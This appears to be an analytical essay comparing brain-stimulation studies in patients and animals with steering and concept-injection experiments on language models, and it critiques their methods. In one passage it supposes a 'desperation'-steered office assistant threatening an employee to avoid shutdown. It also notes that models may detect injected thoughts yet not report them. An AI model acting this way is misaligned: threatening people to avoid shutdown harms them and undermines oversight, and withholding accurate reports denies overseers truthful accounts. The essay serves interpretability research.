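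*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the parietal cortex forms intentions and the motor cortex only carries them out. The researchers worked with a paralysed man who had 96 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. A computer used signals from these electrodes to detect when he intended to close his hand, and stimulators on his arm then closed it. The researchers could therefore leave the stimulators off when he intended to close his hand, or use them to close it when he didn't.

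The motor cortex was active when he intended to move and his hand stayed still. Some activity was bound to appear on those trials, because the computer was using the same electrodes to detect when he intended to move. The timing is more informative. He used a clock to report when each intention began, and on average the activity rose about 14 milliseconds later, with an uncertainty of about 120 milliseconds. So the motor cortex may take part in the experience of intending, though the evidence comes from recordings in one man whose brain had lost its normal connection to his hand.

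### The will to persevere

In 2013 Josef Parvizi and colleagues at Stanford described two patients who felt something broader than an urge to move a limb. The electrodes were in the anterior midcingulate cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobe. The first man felt as if he were "riding into a storm" and had to find a way through (quoted in Yong, 2013, *Electric Brain Stimulation Triggers Eye-of-the-Tiger Effect*). The second felt a shaky sensation in his neck, worried that something bad was about to happen, and felt he would have to fight his way past it. Both had these feelings every time the team stimulated the site and never in sham trials. Stimulation 5 mm away did not produce them.

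The first man called the feeling "more of a positive thing" and talked about pushing harder only after Parvizi asked whether it was negative or positive. Offering those two options could have shaped his answer, but he had already described the storm and the need to get across. When Parvizi questioned the second patient, he knew what the first had said, which could have influenced his questions. Expectation alone is unlikely to have caused either report, because Fox and Parvizi's sham trials never produced anything so complex.

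The descriptions also matched a theory that some of the researchers already held. Quanta Magazine's *Inside a Brain Circuit, the Will to Press On* (2013) quotes William Seeley, who said that the patients' language "really resonated" with his view of what the region does. Seeley was not involved in the study, but he and one of its researchers, Michael Greicius, had first described the network that includes the region. Lyu and colleagues later recorded a similar mixture of foreboding and confidence in the cingulate cortex. Their data partly overlap with earlier publications, so they may be describing a patient who had already been reported.

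The patients could have first felt a racing heart and a tight chest, then interpreted them as the approach of a challenge, much as Penfield's patient J. V. may have interpreted a noise as a scolding family. Either way, nobody tested whether the patients persevered at anything. A team could give a patient unsolvable puzzles, with real stimulation during some and sham stimulation during others, and time how long the patient keeps trying. Similar evidence comes from rodents, which give up more easily when food is hard to reach if their version of the anterior cingulate cortex is damaged.

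Stimulation can also produce an intrusive thought without any wish to act on it, which neurologists call a forced thought. The prefrontal patient who found himself thinking about a children's summer game had something like this. The few such reports describe a topic coming to mind more than a change in what the patient wanted. Steering GPT-2-XL with the wedding vector resembles a forced thought more than an urge, since it showed only that the topic came up more often.

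### Why flexible behaviour may still lack an aim

Delgado wrote that stimulation could motivate an animal to press a lever, but could not make it perform the necessary movements if it did not want to. This suggests that an experimenter can test for an induced desire by moving the lever. If the current has made the animal want to press it, the animal will find its own way there.

Adapting to obstacles is not enough by itself to show an induced urge, as Delgado's monkey Ludy shows. Five seconds of current in her red nucleus, a midbrain structure involved in movement, made her turn her head, stand on two feet, circle to the right, climb a pole, come down, growl, and often attack a subordinate monkey. Current 3 mm away only made her yawn. She avoided obstacles during the sequence and fought with her usual tactics. But the steps came in the same order through more than 20,000 stimulations and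 had no obvious common purpose. To learn whether she wanted to be somewhere high, Delgado would have had to remove the pole and see whether she climbed something else.

A steered model's fluency is misleading in the same way. The model may work a wedding into a detective story with correct grammar and a plausible plot. That requires a lot of adaptation to the prompt, but the model may do it without trying to achieve anything.

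### Tests for a steered model

Suppose a vector labelled "thrift" makes a travel-booking model choose cheaper tickets. The vector may have raised the odds of certain words, or of any option with a low price beside it. Or the model may now choose whatever costs the traveller least overall. These explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Certain words | Any low price | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
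| Give the task in Japanese and ask for only a ticket number | Little effect | Cheaper ticket | Cheaper ticket |
| Swap which ticket is A and which is B | Choice stays with the letter | Choice follows the price | Choice follows the price |
| Offer a £40 ticket that requires a £50 hotel room, or a £60 ticket that doesn't | No consistent effect | £40 ticket | £60 ticket |
| Put the best fare on a second page | No consistent effect | Cheapest ticket on the first page | Looks at the second page |

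The hotel test is the most useful of these because the ticket that achieves the aim is different from the one that matches the label. In most steering evaluations, the same choice does both, so a model that follows surface features scores as well as one that pursues the aim.

Two controls are necessary. The unsteered model has to choose differently often enough for an effect to be visible, so it helps to offer something that competes with price, such as comfort. The steered model also has to be able to pass the hotel test. If it can't add £40 and £50 at that steering strength, it will fail whatever its aim. The researcher can check this by keeping the vector on and telling the model in the prompt to minimise the total cost.

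### Swapping the labels

The second test in the table gives a number for how much of an effect belongs to the label. Let g₁ be the change that steering makes to the log odds of answering "A" over "B" when A is the cheap ticket, and g₂ the change when B is the cheap ticket. Then

S = (g₁ − g₂)/2
T = (g₁ + g₂)/2

S is the part that follows the meaning, and T is the part that stays with the letter. If g₁ is 1.5 and g₂ is −0.5, then S is 1 and T is 0.5. A researcher who always made A the cheap ticket would have attributed all 1.5 to thrift.

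Shih and colleagues ran this test on function vectors, the oversized vectors that made models do word tasks such as translation despite shuffled examples. They kept the task the same but had the models answer with one of two arbitrary labels, and swapped which label stood for the correct answer. If a vector had made the model better at the task in general, S should have been positive. It was negative in both models:

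| Model | Vectors tested | S: follows the correct answer | T: stays with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7 | −0.315 | −1.094 |
| Llama | 5 | −0.250 | 0.225 |

We can calculate from these averages that steering pushed Qwen towards the second label by about 1.41 when that label was wrong and by 0.78 when it was right. Most of the effect was therefore a preference for the second label. In Llama, steering made almost no difference when the first label was right (−0.03), but pushed the model towards that label by about 0.48 when it was wrong.

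As Shih and colleagues argue, the result is evidence against the idea that the vectors carried an abstract signal for "the correct answer". It also doesn't support the idea that the vectors gave the models the task as an aim. But S could be negative partly because steering damaged the models' ability to use the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%, so a large push could easily have disrupted this ability. Shih and colleagues found that S became even more negative when they kept only the pairs that a model had solved under both assignments. This rules out Llama's weaker grasp of the labels as the reason for the negative sign, but it also selects the pairs on which steering could reduce performance the most.

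The experiment would be more decisive with capability checks. The researcher could add an unrelated vector of the same norm and see whether S falls by a similar amount. If it does, the fall is a general effect of adding a vector that large. If S falls only with the function vector, something about that vector interferes with the new answer format.

### Following an aim over several steps

Tasks with several steps are harder for a vector that only favours certain words, since the right word changes from step to step. When Shih and colleagues flipped a hidden bit, the change lasted as the model went on to write its own sequence of states. Under the D₈ rules, about 86% of items followed the edited version at each of the next three states. The change persisted less strongly under Q₈.

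That edit changed the information the model used but not its aim, which was still to apply each move and write down the result. Similarly, a person who misreads a clock and leaves for the station an hour early has a false belief about the time but still wants to catch the same train.

When a task has several steps, the steered model's early text can also influence its later choices. If it begins by writing "I'll look for the cheapest way to do this", it may behave thriftily from then on because it is following that sentence, not because the vector is still affecting its choices. To check, the researcher can prefill an unsteered model's reply with the same sentence, which means placing it there as if the model had written it. If the unsteered model then books the same tickets, the steering may have directly changed only the opening sentence.

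Vectors labelled with emotions need these tests too, particularly when they change which action a model chooses. Suppose a "desperation" vector makes a model working as an office assistant threaten an employee who is about to shut it down. Choosing to make a threat takes more than a shift towards gloomy words. But desperate characters in fiction often make threats, so the vector may have made a threat more likely as the next event in the story, whether or not the threat would prevent the shutdown.

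The researcher can write one version in which the employee has no power to stop the shutdown, and another in which the model could stop it by filing a routine form. If steering has made the model try harder to stay on, the model should make fewer threats in the first version and file the form more often in the second. If threats are equally common in all versions, the vector has probably made the model more likely to threaten people whether or not that helps it stay on. The model would still be dangerous, and removing its reasons to fear a shutdown wouldn't make it safer.

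## Weighing the reasons given for an induced act

Delgado asked a patient to explain movements he had induced by stimulating the front part of the internal capsule, a thick band of fibres connecting the cortex with deeper parts of the brain. The current made the patient turn their head and slowly shift their body to one side, as if searching for something. Six stimulations over two days all had a similar effect. The patient thought the movements were spontaneous and always gave a sensible reason for them. Delgado quotes four answers: the patient was looking for slippers, had heard a noise, felt restless, or had been looking under the bed.

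Delgado found it hard to tell whether the current had caused a movement that the patient then tried to justify, or a hallucination that made the patient move and look around. If it was a hallucination, "I heard a noise" was a correct explanation, because the patient turned after hearing a noise, even though there was none in the room. People often leave out this uncertainty when they retell the story as proof that people make up reasons for movements they didn't choose.

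The current could also have produced an urge to look around, like the urges other patients felt to move an arm or lick their lips. "Restless" describes such an urge quite well, and the patient may have added the slippers to make sense of it.

The answers don't settle the matter. Their variety is weak evidence against a single fixed hallucination, but stimulating one site can evoke different experiences on different trials, and different answers can be compatible, since someone looking for slippers may well look under the bed. Delgado also doesn't report the current, any sham trials or how soon he asked his question.

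Three further tests would have helped. In the first, he could have lowered the current until the patient stopped moving, and then asked whether they noticed anything. If the patient reported a noise, they couldn't be justifying a movement, because they hadn't made one. If they noticed nothing, the result would be less informative, because a hallucination might need as much current as the movement did.

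He could also have measured whether the movement or the experience came first. Electrodes on the neck muscles would show when the movement began, and the patient could press a button on hearing something or wanting to look. A press before the muscles became active would be good evidence that the experience came first, but a later press would be ambiguous because pressing a button takes time.

Finally, he could have handed the patient the slippers before switching on the current. If the patient still turned but gave another reason, the slippers probably weren't why the patient had turned before.

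The order of events matters in the same way for evoked emotions. McGettigan's *Commentary on “Neural correlates of mirth and laughter”* discusses two patients who felt amused when surgeons stimulated the underside of the left temporal lobe. In one, muscle recordings showed that the upper lip twitched on one side before the patient smiled, laughed and reported amusement. The feeling may have come from the movement, or from the patient's attempt to make sense of an odd sensation in the face. The other patient felt amused while hearing a familiar melody, so the current may have evoked the music first. McGettigan suggests checking whether the earliest facial movements look like a real smile, which involves the muscles around the eyes as well as the mouth.

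### Laughing at whatever was in view

*Electric current stimulates laughter* (Fried, Wilson and colleagues, 1998) describes a clearer case of a mistaken reason, in a 16-year-old girl with epilepsy called AK. According to Singh (1999), in *The secrets of mirth control*, the team stimulated 85 sites in her brain. In one area of the left frontal lobe, about the size of a postage stamp, the current made her smile. As the current increased, she giggled and then laughed loudly. She also felt gleeful. Each time the team asked what was funny, she named whatever she was looking at. She told the surgeons, "You guys are just so funny, standing around like that."

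This is better evidence than Delgado's because the patient's explanation changed while the stimulated area stayed the same. The current could account for all her laughter, but no single object or person could. Much of what she said may still have been true. Amused people find things funny, so the surgeons may really have looked funny to her, even though she was mistaken about what made her laugh.

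Other patients in a similar position didn't find a reason. Fernández-Baca Vaca, Lüders and colleagues (2011), in *Mirth and laughter elicited during brain stimulation*, describe a 55-year-old woman who laughed and felt amused all six times they stimulated a site in her left frontal lobe, in two sessions on different days. She said things like "you guys are making me laugh" and "something was making me laugh". But when they asked what was funny, she couldn't say, and described a feeling as if somebody were joking with her. Her laughter sometimes made the doctors and technicians laugh too, so their laughter was an obvious explanation she could have given.

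Patients do not generally invent reasons for induced acts. *Laughter as a Subject and a Tool for Interdisciplinary Investigations* (Sugano, da Silva Costa and colleagues, 2025) reviews further cases, including people who felt joy together with an urge to laugh that they could neither control nor explain. The patient in *Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth, induced by electrical stimulation* (Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues, 2006) smiled and laughed without feeling amused. Many patients also deny that an evoked movement was their own, as Delgado's patient did when his hand closed against his will.

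Patients might be more likely to invent a reason when the current also produces the feeling that normally goes with the act. AK fits, and so does the man whose hand closed, since he had no wish to close it. The people who felt joy but couldn't explain their laughter don't fit. We can't tell from case reports how common invented reasons are, because a patient who is looking for slippers is more likely to get into print than one who says "I don't know".

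### Mistaken reasons without stimulation

Two famous lines of research often appear alongside these cases, although neither involved electrical stimulation. The first is neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work on split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres to control epilepsy. In most people, only the left hemisphere produces speech, and it receives what the eyes see on the right.

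In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe showing a chicken's claw to one patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. He then chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left, which the right hemisphere controls. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow. When they asked him why he had chosen those pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

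The researchers had chosen the pictures, so they had a much better idea of the real cause than Delgado did. The case is good evidence that someone can give a fluent, confident reason for an act without access to its cause. But this patient lacked access because an operation had disconnected the two hemispheres. AK's hemispheres were still connected, so her mistake needs a different explanation.

Healthy people make such mistakes too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe students who memorised word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Students who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight sets of words, the share of answers that the pairs were meant to prompt rose from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their answers, the students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide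 was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When asked directly about the pairs, only about a third thought they had probably had an effect.

These results show that people can overlook a real influence on what they say, but not that any particular student's reason was false. At those rates, about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it without the word pair, and some may have said "Tide" because their mother used it. Likewise, if steering makes an answer more common, that doesn't show that the reason given for it in a particular response is false.

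Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only read about an experiment tended to name the same influences as its participants. They concluded that participants often rely on common ideas about what causes what, instead of observing their own thinking. If so, a reason can sound plausible because anybody would have guessed it.

### A word placed in Claude's reply

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) ran an experiment similar to the slippers case on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked it to say immediately what word it thought about while reading. He prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread", in place of Claude's own answer, then asked whether Claude had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

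He then ran the same conversation with a vector for "bread" added to the activations on the sentence before the prefilled word. He had made the vector by the usual method for concept injection, using 100 other words for comparison. With the vector added, Claude could accept "bread" as the word it had intended and make up a reason why it had come to mind. In one published example, Claude backed away from its explanation as too strange, and in another it confidently gave a more plausible one.

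To measure the effect, Lindsey used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a prefilled word. He compared the rate at which Claude disowned the word, which he called the apology rate, under several conditions:

| Vector | Where Lindsey added it | Result in Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | Claude usually disowned the word |
| Matching the prefilled word | On the sentence, before the prefill | Claude disowned it significantly less often at some layers |
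| For a random other word | On the sentence, before the prefill | Served as a control for adding any concept vector at all |
| Matching the prefilled word | On the question after the prefill | No similar reduction |

The last row matters because adding the vector there should also have worked if thinking about bread while answering the question were enough to make Claude claim the word. Lindsey also checked whether Claude could still copy out the sentence, to make sure the vector hadn't overwritten the text.

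The apology rate measures whether Claude accepted the word, but provides little information about the reasons Claude gave. Lindsey cut off each answer after at most 20 tokens, which was usually enough to make the verdict clear but left little room for an explanation. Another Claude model then classified each answer as claiming or disowning the word, and an answer that claimed the word and later retreated did not count as an apology. The examples show that Claude can invent a reason, but the experiment doesn't measure how often it does.

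The effect was strongest just over halfway through Claude Opus 4.1's layers. When Lindsey instead asked the model to detect or name an injected concept, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through, but adding the vector there did not work in the prefill experiment. So being ready to say "bread" is not enough to make the model accept "bread" as its own word. The check may happen in layers between the two, in which case a vector added at the later layer would arrive too late to influence it.

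Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed larger reductions than the older models, though many of those showed some reduction. The small reductions call for caution because Lindsey reported each model's largest reduction over all the layers and strengths he tried. Suppose a model apologizes for the word 90% of the time whatever the vector, and a researcher tests 50 combinations of layer and strength with 50 trials each. The lowest apology rate among them will typically be around 80%, a drop of 10 points by chance. Scoring the best combination on fresh items, as in *AxBench*, would remove this problem.

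### A stored intention or a judgement of likelihood

Claude may have accepted "bread" because it compared the word with a stored record of what it had been about to say and found a match. If so, the injected vector had falsified that record.

Alternatively, Claude may have judged how likely anyone was to say "bread" after that sentence. The vector may have made the sentence seem related to bread, even though Claude could still copy its words correctly. "Bread" would then look like a natural response, and Claude could accept it without consulting any intention.

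The controls don't clearly separate these readings. On both readings, a vector applied to the later question should fail, because it would neither create a false earlier intention nor change how Claude had understood the sentence. The experiment is evidence against the idea that Claude ignores its earlier activations and works everything out again from the text, because the text was the same with and without the vector.

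The readings may also overlap. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the reply with the model's earlier activations and estimate how likely the reply was. Before a model produces a word, its "intention" is largely a prediction of that word, so consulting the intention and judging the likelihood could be the same process. We still don't know whether the stored information is about the coming reply or only about the sentence.

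G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, provide further evidence from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave the model an open request, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and prefilled the answer with "Haggis is". After finishing the answer, the model had to report whether someone had prefilled the beginning. Before it reported this, the researchers replaced the information it had stored at the tokens of the open request with the information from a request to describe haggis.

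They tested this on five topics where the model reliably noticed the prefill. Without the swap, the probability it gave to the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. With the swap, it fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had chosen the topic itself, swapping in a request about something else could also make it wrongly report a prefill. This happened for all eight topics with at least one timing of the swap, but for only five when the swap began at the first token of the answer.

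G. and Lindsey had also found directions in the model's activations that tracked how surprising the latest token was. They split the effect of the swap into a part along these and related directions and a part outside them. The first part alone did not change the verdict, and the second reproduced the whole effect. So the verdict did not depend on this particular signal of surprise, which is evidence against one simple version of the likelihood reading. The model could still have estimated likelihood in another way.

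The swap doesn't isolate an intention either, because the stored information includes the request to describe haggis as well as any plan for answering it. From the request alone, a model could reasonably treat "Haggis is" as a natural way to begin, whether or not it also detected a plan.

A more precise test would inject "bread" only at the last token before the reply, where the model is about to choose its word. If the model then accepts the prefill, it is probably relying on a record of the coming word, since its activations on the sentence haven't changed. If it accepts the prefill only when "bread" is injected on the sentence, it is more likely to be judging how well the word fits what it read. Models also use other clues. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that whether models disown prefilled text depends partly on its style and on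 whether the task succeeded.

### Testing a reason by changing the supposed cause

Claude's reason for saying "bread" doesn't help to choose between these readings, however plausible it sounds. Once the model has accepted the word, it has to connect "bread" with the sentence, and it can find a connection in the text whether it consulted an intention or judged a likelihood. A test similar to asking outsiders to guess can show how much the reason depends on the model's internal state. A researcher gives the same conversation to a copy without the vector, prefills "Yes, I meant to say that because", and lets it continue. If the copy gives the same reasons about as often, they contain little information about what the vector did.

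A direct test of the reason itself is to change what it mentions. Suppose the model says that it thought of bread because the sentence mentioned an oven. The researcher replaces the oven with a cupboard and runs both sentences with and without the bread vector. With invented numbers, the model might accept the word this often:

| | Sentence with an oven | Sentence with a cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Bread vector | 72% | 70% |
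| No vector | 8% | 6% |

The oven adds 2 percentage points and the vector adds 64, so the stated reason is at best a very small part of the cause. If acceptance with the vector fell to 25% when the oven was removed, the oven would be a real part of the cause, although the explanation would still omit the vector. The new explanations are also worth reading. One that now cites the cupboard as the reminder of bread would resemble those of AK, who found something funny wherever she looked.

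The same test works for steered decisions. Suppose a travel-booking model steered with a "thrift" vector chooses the cheap ticket and gives as its reason that the traveller is a student. The researcher can change the traveller to a well-paid surgeon and keep the rest of the prompt the same. If the model still chooses the cheap ticket just as often, its choice did not depend on the traveller being a student. The researcher also needs to run both prompts on the unsteered model, because the traveller's income may affect its choice when the vector is not there to override that effect.

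Some reasons are only about the subject's internal state. Delgado's patient said they were restless, and a model may say that a word was on its mind. Researchers can't test such a claim directly by rewriting a sentence or moving the slippers. They have to change the internal state and see whether the report changes with it.

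## Asking whether the subject can tell that it was stimulated

A patient can be wrong about why she acted and still know that the electrode caused the act. The man whose hand closed against his will knew at once that the electrode was responsible, but the patient who kept looking for slippers thought the movements were spontaneous. Nobody had asked either patient to distinguish evoked acts from their own, so we learn little from their remarks about how well people can do this.

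Klemm (2010), in *Free will debates*, pointed out that when Desmurget's team evoked wishes to move, they did not test whether patients could tell these wishes from natural ones. He considers this test crucial, because he thinks an evoked intention can stand in for a natural one only if patients can't tell them apart. That standard may be too strict, since a patient might recognise an evoked urge by a tingle that comes with it, even if the urge itself is just like her own.

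Sham trials don't show whether a patient can tell an evoked urge from her own, because they compare current with no current. A patient who correctly reports nothing on a sham trial has only distinguished an urge from the absence of one. A better test would have her signal every urge to press a button while a computer adds weak current at random moments. After each urge, she would say whether it was her own or caused by the current. If half of the urges were evoked, she would be right 50% of the time by guessing. Researchers would also need to stimulate a nearby site where current causes a tingle but no urge, to find out whether she was relying on the tingle.

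### Concept injection, step by step

Researchers have run many tests of this general kind on models. The original, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, worked as follows:

1. Lindsey told Claude that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials.
2. He made a vector for a word such as "bread" in the usual way, by comparison with other words.
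3. He asked whether Claude detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. He added the vector from the line break before this question to the end of Claude's answer.
4. Another Claude model graded the answer. Claude succeeded only if it said that it noticed a thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named the right one.

Lindsey set four criteria for calling a report introspective:

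- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report would have been different if the internal state had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it learned to say so in training fails this one.
- Internality: the model doesn't work out its state by reading its own output. If it writes three sentences about bread and then concludes that someone injected bread, it fails.
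- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it has a thought about bread, and isn't just driven to say "bread".

He did not demonstrate the fourth criterion directly. The order of the answer is indirect evidence for it, since a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, but it is not obvious why it would produce a "yes" first.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would also have no false alarms in 100 trials about 5% of the time, so Opus 4.1's rate is low but may not be zero. The 20% figure is a poor guide to current models because Opus 4.1 dates from 2025 and later work found that success depends heavily on training.

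Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect. At the length of a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength Lindsey mainly used, Claude reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials. Those 9 are detections only, because a random vector has no correct name, whereas the 20% for concept vectors counts only trials in which Claude also named the concept correctly. The gap in detection is therefore wider than the gap between 9% and 20%. This is good evidence that Claude wasn't simply responding to the length of the vector, although later layers may respond weakly to random directions for other reasons, as described earlier.

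Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, suggest a less interesting explanation, which is that the vector may make the model plan to talk about bread, and saying "yes" is the easiest way to do so. In their pilot tests, asking for a one-word answer made detection much rarer. Lindsey had tried to rule this out by telling Claude to discuss any concept it liked if it found no injected thought. Claude could then mention bread without saying "yes", but it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

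### A general leaning towards "yes"

Steering could also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. This check can miss a real bias because, as with the steered claims of consciousness, steering that clearly raises the rate of "yes" on one question may barely raise it on another where "yes" starts out much less likely.

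*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) therefore directly compared the scores that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave to "yes" and "no". With the strongest injection at the earliest layer, the gap between the two scores moved by 3.19 on the question about injections and by 3.22 on factual questions. The two shifts were almost identical across all 40 combinations of layer and strength. In that model, a bias towards "yes" explained all the apparent detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reached the same conclusion with a similar test.

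The result doesn't hold for every model. vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* describes injecting a "cat" vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it read the first part of a conversation, then removing the vector and asking the question. The model wrote that there was no injected thought, but the probability of "yes" had risen slightly. It rose much further when the prompt included a long explanation of how a model might be able to introspect. The last column below is calculated from the published probabilities:

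| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.150% | 0.522% | 3.5 |
| With the explanation | 0.757% | 53.1% | 149 |
| With the explanation, but a false location for the injection | 3.30% | 22.3% | 8.4 |
| With meaningless filler of the same length | 0.020% | 4.20% | 219 |
| With the explanation, asking factual questions | 0.001% | 0.005% | about 5 |

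The injection multiplied the odds of a "yes" at least as much with meaningless filler as with the explanation, so the explanation mostly raised the starting point, even though it seems to make the difference in percentage points. The extra length probably mattered more, because it gave the vector more tokens to act on. Unlike the short prompt's factor of 3.5, the factor of 149 is still far above the factor for factual questions, and a uniform leaning towards "yes" can't explain that gap.

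### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

The largest replication is Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They used 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50, and two of the largest open models, a Qwen with 235 billion parameters and a Llama with 405 billion. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With injections, the results depended on the layer:

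| | Highest detection rate | Highest rate of naming the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 53.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) |
| Llama | 31.7% (layer 30) | 12.9% (layer 30) |

These rates leave out incoherent answers, which were common at high strengths.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 wrong guesses). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. It may be a default word for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so the same explanation doesn't work for Llama.

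Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with limited access to the injected concept would make related mistakes, such as "flour" for "bread", whereas the wrong guesses were unrelated to the concept. Their grading weakens this argument, because they told the grader to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood. "Flour" would probably have counted as correct, so near misses could hardly appear among the wrong answers. The many guesses of "apple" are better evidence, because few of the 821 concepts are related to fruit.

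They also looked for a bias towards "yes", and found little on plain factual questions. When the models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without steering, but on factual questions steering lowered those odds. Hahami and colleagues found the opposite in the small Llama.

The steered model gave more false "yes" answers to questions in the same format as the real one. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that on half of the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands. At layer 30 and strength 6, the steered model claimed to have hands 29% of the time. In a similar setup, it agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the detection rate at the same layers, and Lederman and Mahowald take the difference as a sign of real detection. But a model that leans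 towards "yes" might also agree more readily with a plausible claim than with an absurd one, and the claim that researchers are injecting thoughts into a model is plausible because they can do it.

At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model, about which it had no evidence, as in itself. An earlier version of the paper treated the layers where the two rates differed as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. Lederman and Mahowald then noticed that the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they put the question about Qwen itself into an equally long prompt, its detection rate in the early layers fell too. A short question about another model often still got fewer "yes" answers than a short question about Qwen, but they say they are now less confident in the earlier interpretation.

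Three further experiments tested whether detecting and naming are separate processes.

In the first, they prefilled the model's opening reply with the concept, so that it said "Bread." instead of "Ok." This hint raised naming more than detection at every layer. In Llama at layer 40, detection rose from 28.7% to 36.5% and naming from 8.1% to 17.4%. The odds of detection rose by a factor of 1.4 and the odds of naming by 2.4, although the gains in percentage points were similar. Without an injection, the hint never made the models report a thought.

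In the second, they stopped steering Qwen at the end of the question. Detection hardly changed, but after injections at layers 50 to 90 the model mentioned the concept much less often. Much of the naming at those layers apparently came from the vector pushing the word into the reply. At layers 20 to 40, which include those with the most convincing detection results, stopping made no clear difference to naming, so some information about the concept must have survived from the prompt. As Lederman and Mahowald note, that information could have influenced the answer without the model recognising it as an injected thought.

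The third experiment measured timing. Whether Qwen would report detecting anything was often clear from the first token. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct names came later, at about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35. This is consistent with the model quickly guessing "apple" unless the continuing steering has had time to push it towards the right word.

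Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain their behaviour with plausible guesses. The evidence that models can detect something unusual without identifying it is good, but Lederman and Mahowald may underestimate how much the models can tell about what it is. At layer 30, Llama gave an acceptable name in about four of every ten detections.

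### A circuit that withholds the "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how detection works inside Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and broke down later calculations into features.

They found two kinds of features. Gate features make the model more likely to answer "no" and are most active when the model isn't being steered. Evidence carriers, of which there are hundreds of thousands, each respond to certain directions and become more active as the injection gets stronger. The carriers suppress the gates, and once the gates' activity is low enough, the model can answer "yes".

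Changing the gates' activity changed detection in both directions. When Macar and colleagues kept the injection but returned the top gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate values into runs without an injection, the model falsely reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Returning the gates to normal affected naming less. With a prefill that already claimed detection, the model named the concept in 57.7% of trials before the change and 46.2% after it. Naming therefore depends mostly on something else, as Lederman and Mahowald had found with other methods.

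They also tested whether some concept vectors simply point towards "yes". If a single direction decided the answer, injecting "bread minus justice" and "justice minus bread" could not both produce a detection. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, both directions produced a detection.

But many of the gates are also active around negative answers to ordinary questions. Injections may therefore weaken a general tendency to say "no", which would look much like a bias towards "yes". The gates would be better evidence of a check on the model's own state if they stayed active when a steered model answered the question about hands.

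Training has a large effect on whether a model accurately reports an injected thought. Before Gemma was trained to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, accurate detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and training on good answers alone did not produce it. Removing the refusal direction from the finished Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A model that denies an injection may therefore have detected it but learned not to report it.

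### Finding the injection without saying "yes"

A bias towards answering "yes" doesn't help a model locate an injection. Hahami and colleagues gave their small Llama ten sentences and injected a concept at one of them. At the best layer and strength, the model picked the right sentence 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They swapped the strengths on every pair, so a preference for the first sentence couldn't raise the score. Both abilities disappeared when they injected after roughly the first third of the layers. The model therefore had usable information about the injection, even though it had completely failed the yes-or-no test.

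The model might just name whichever sentence stands out. A researcher could check this by making the same injection and asking which sentence is the dullest. If the model still picks the injected sentence, its answer has little to do with noticing a thought.

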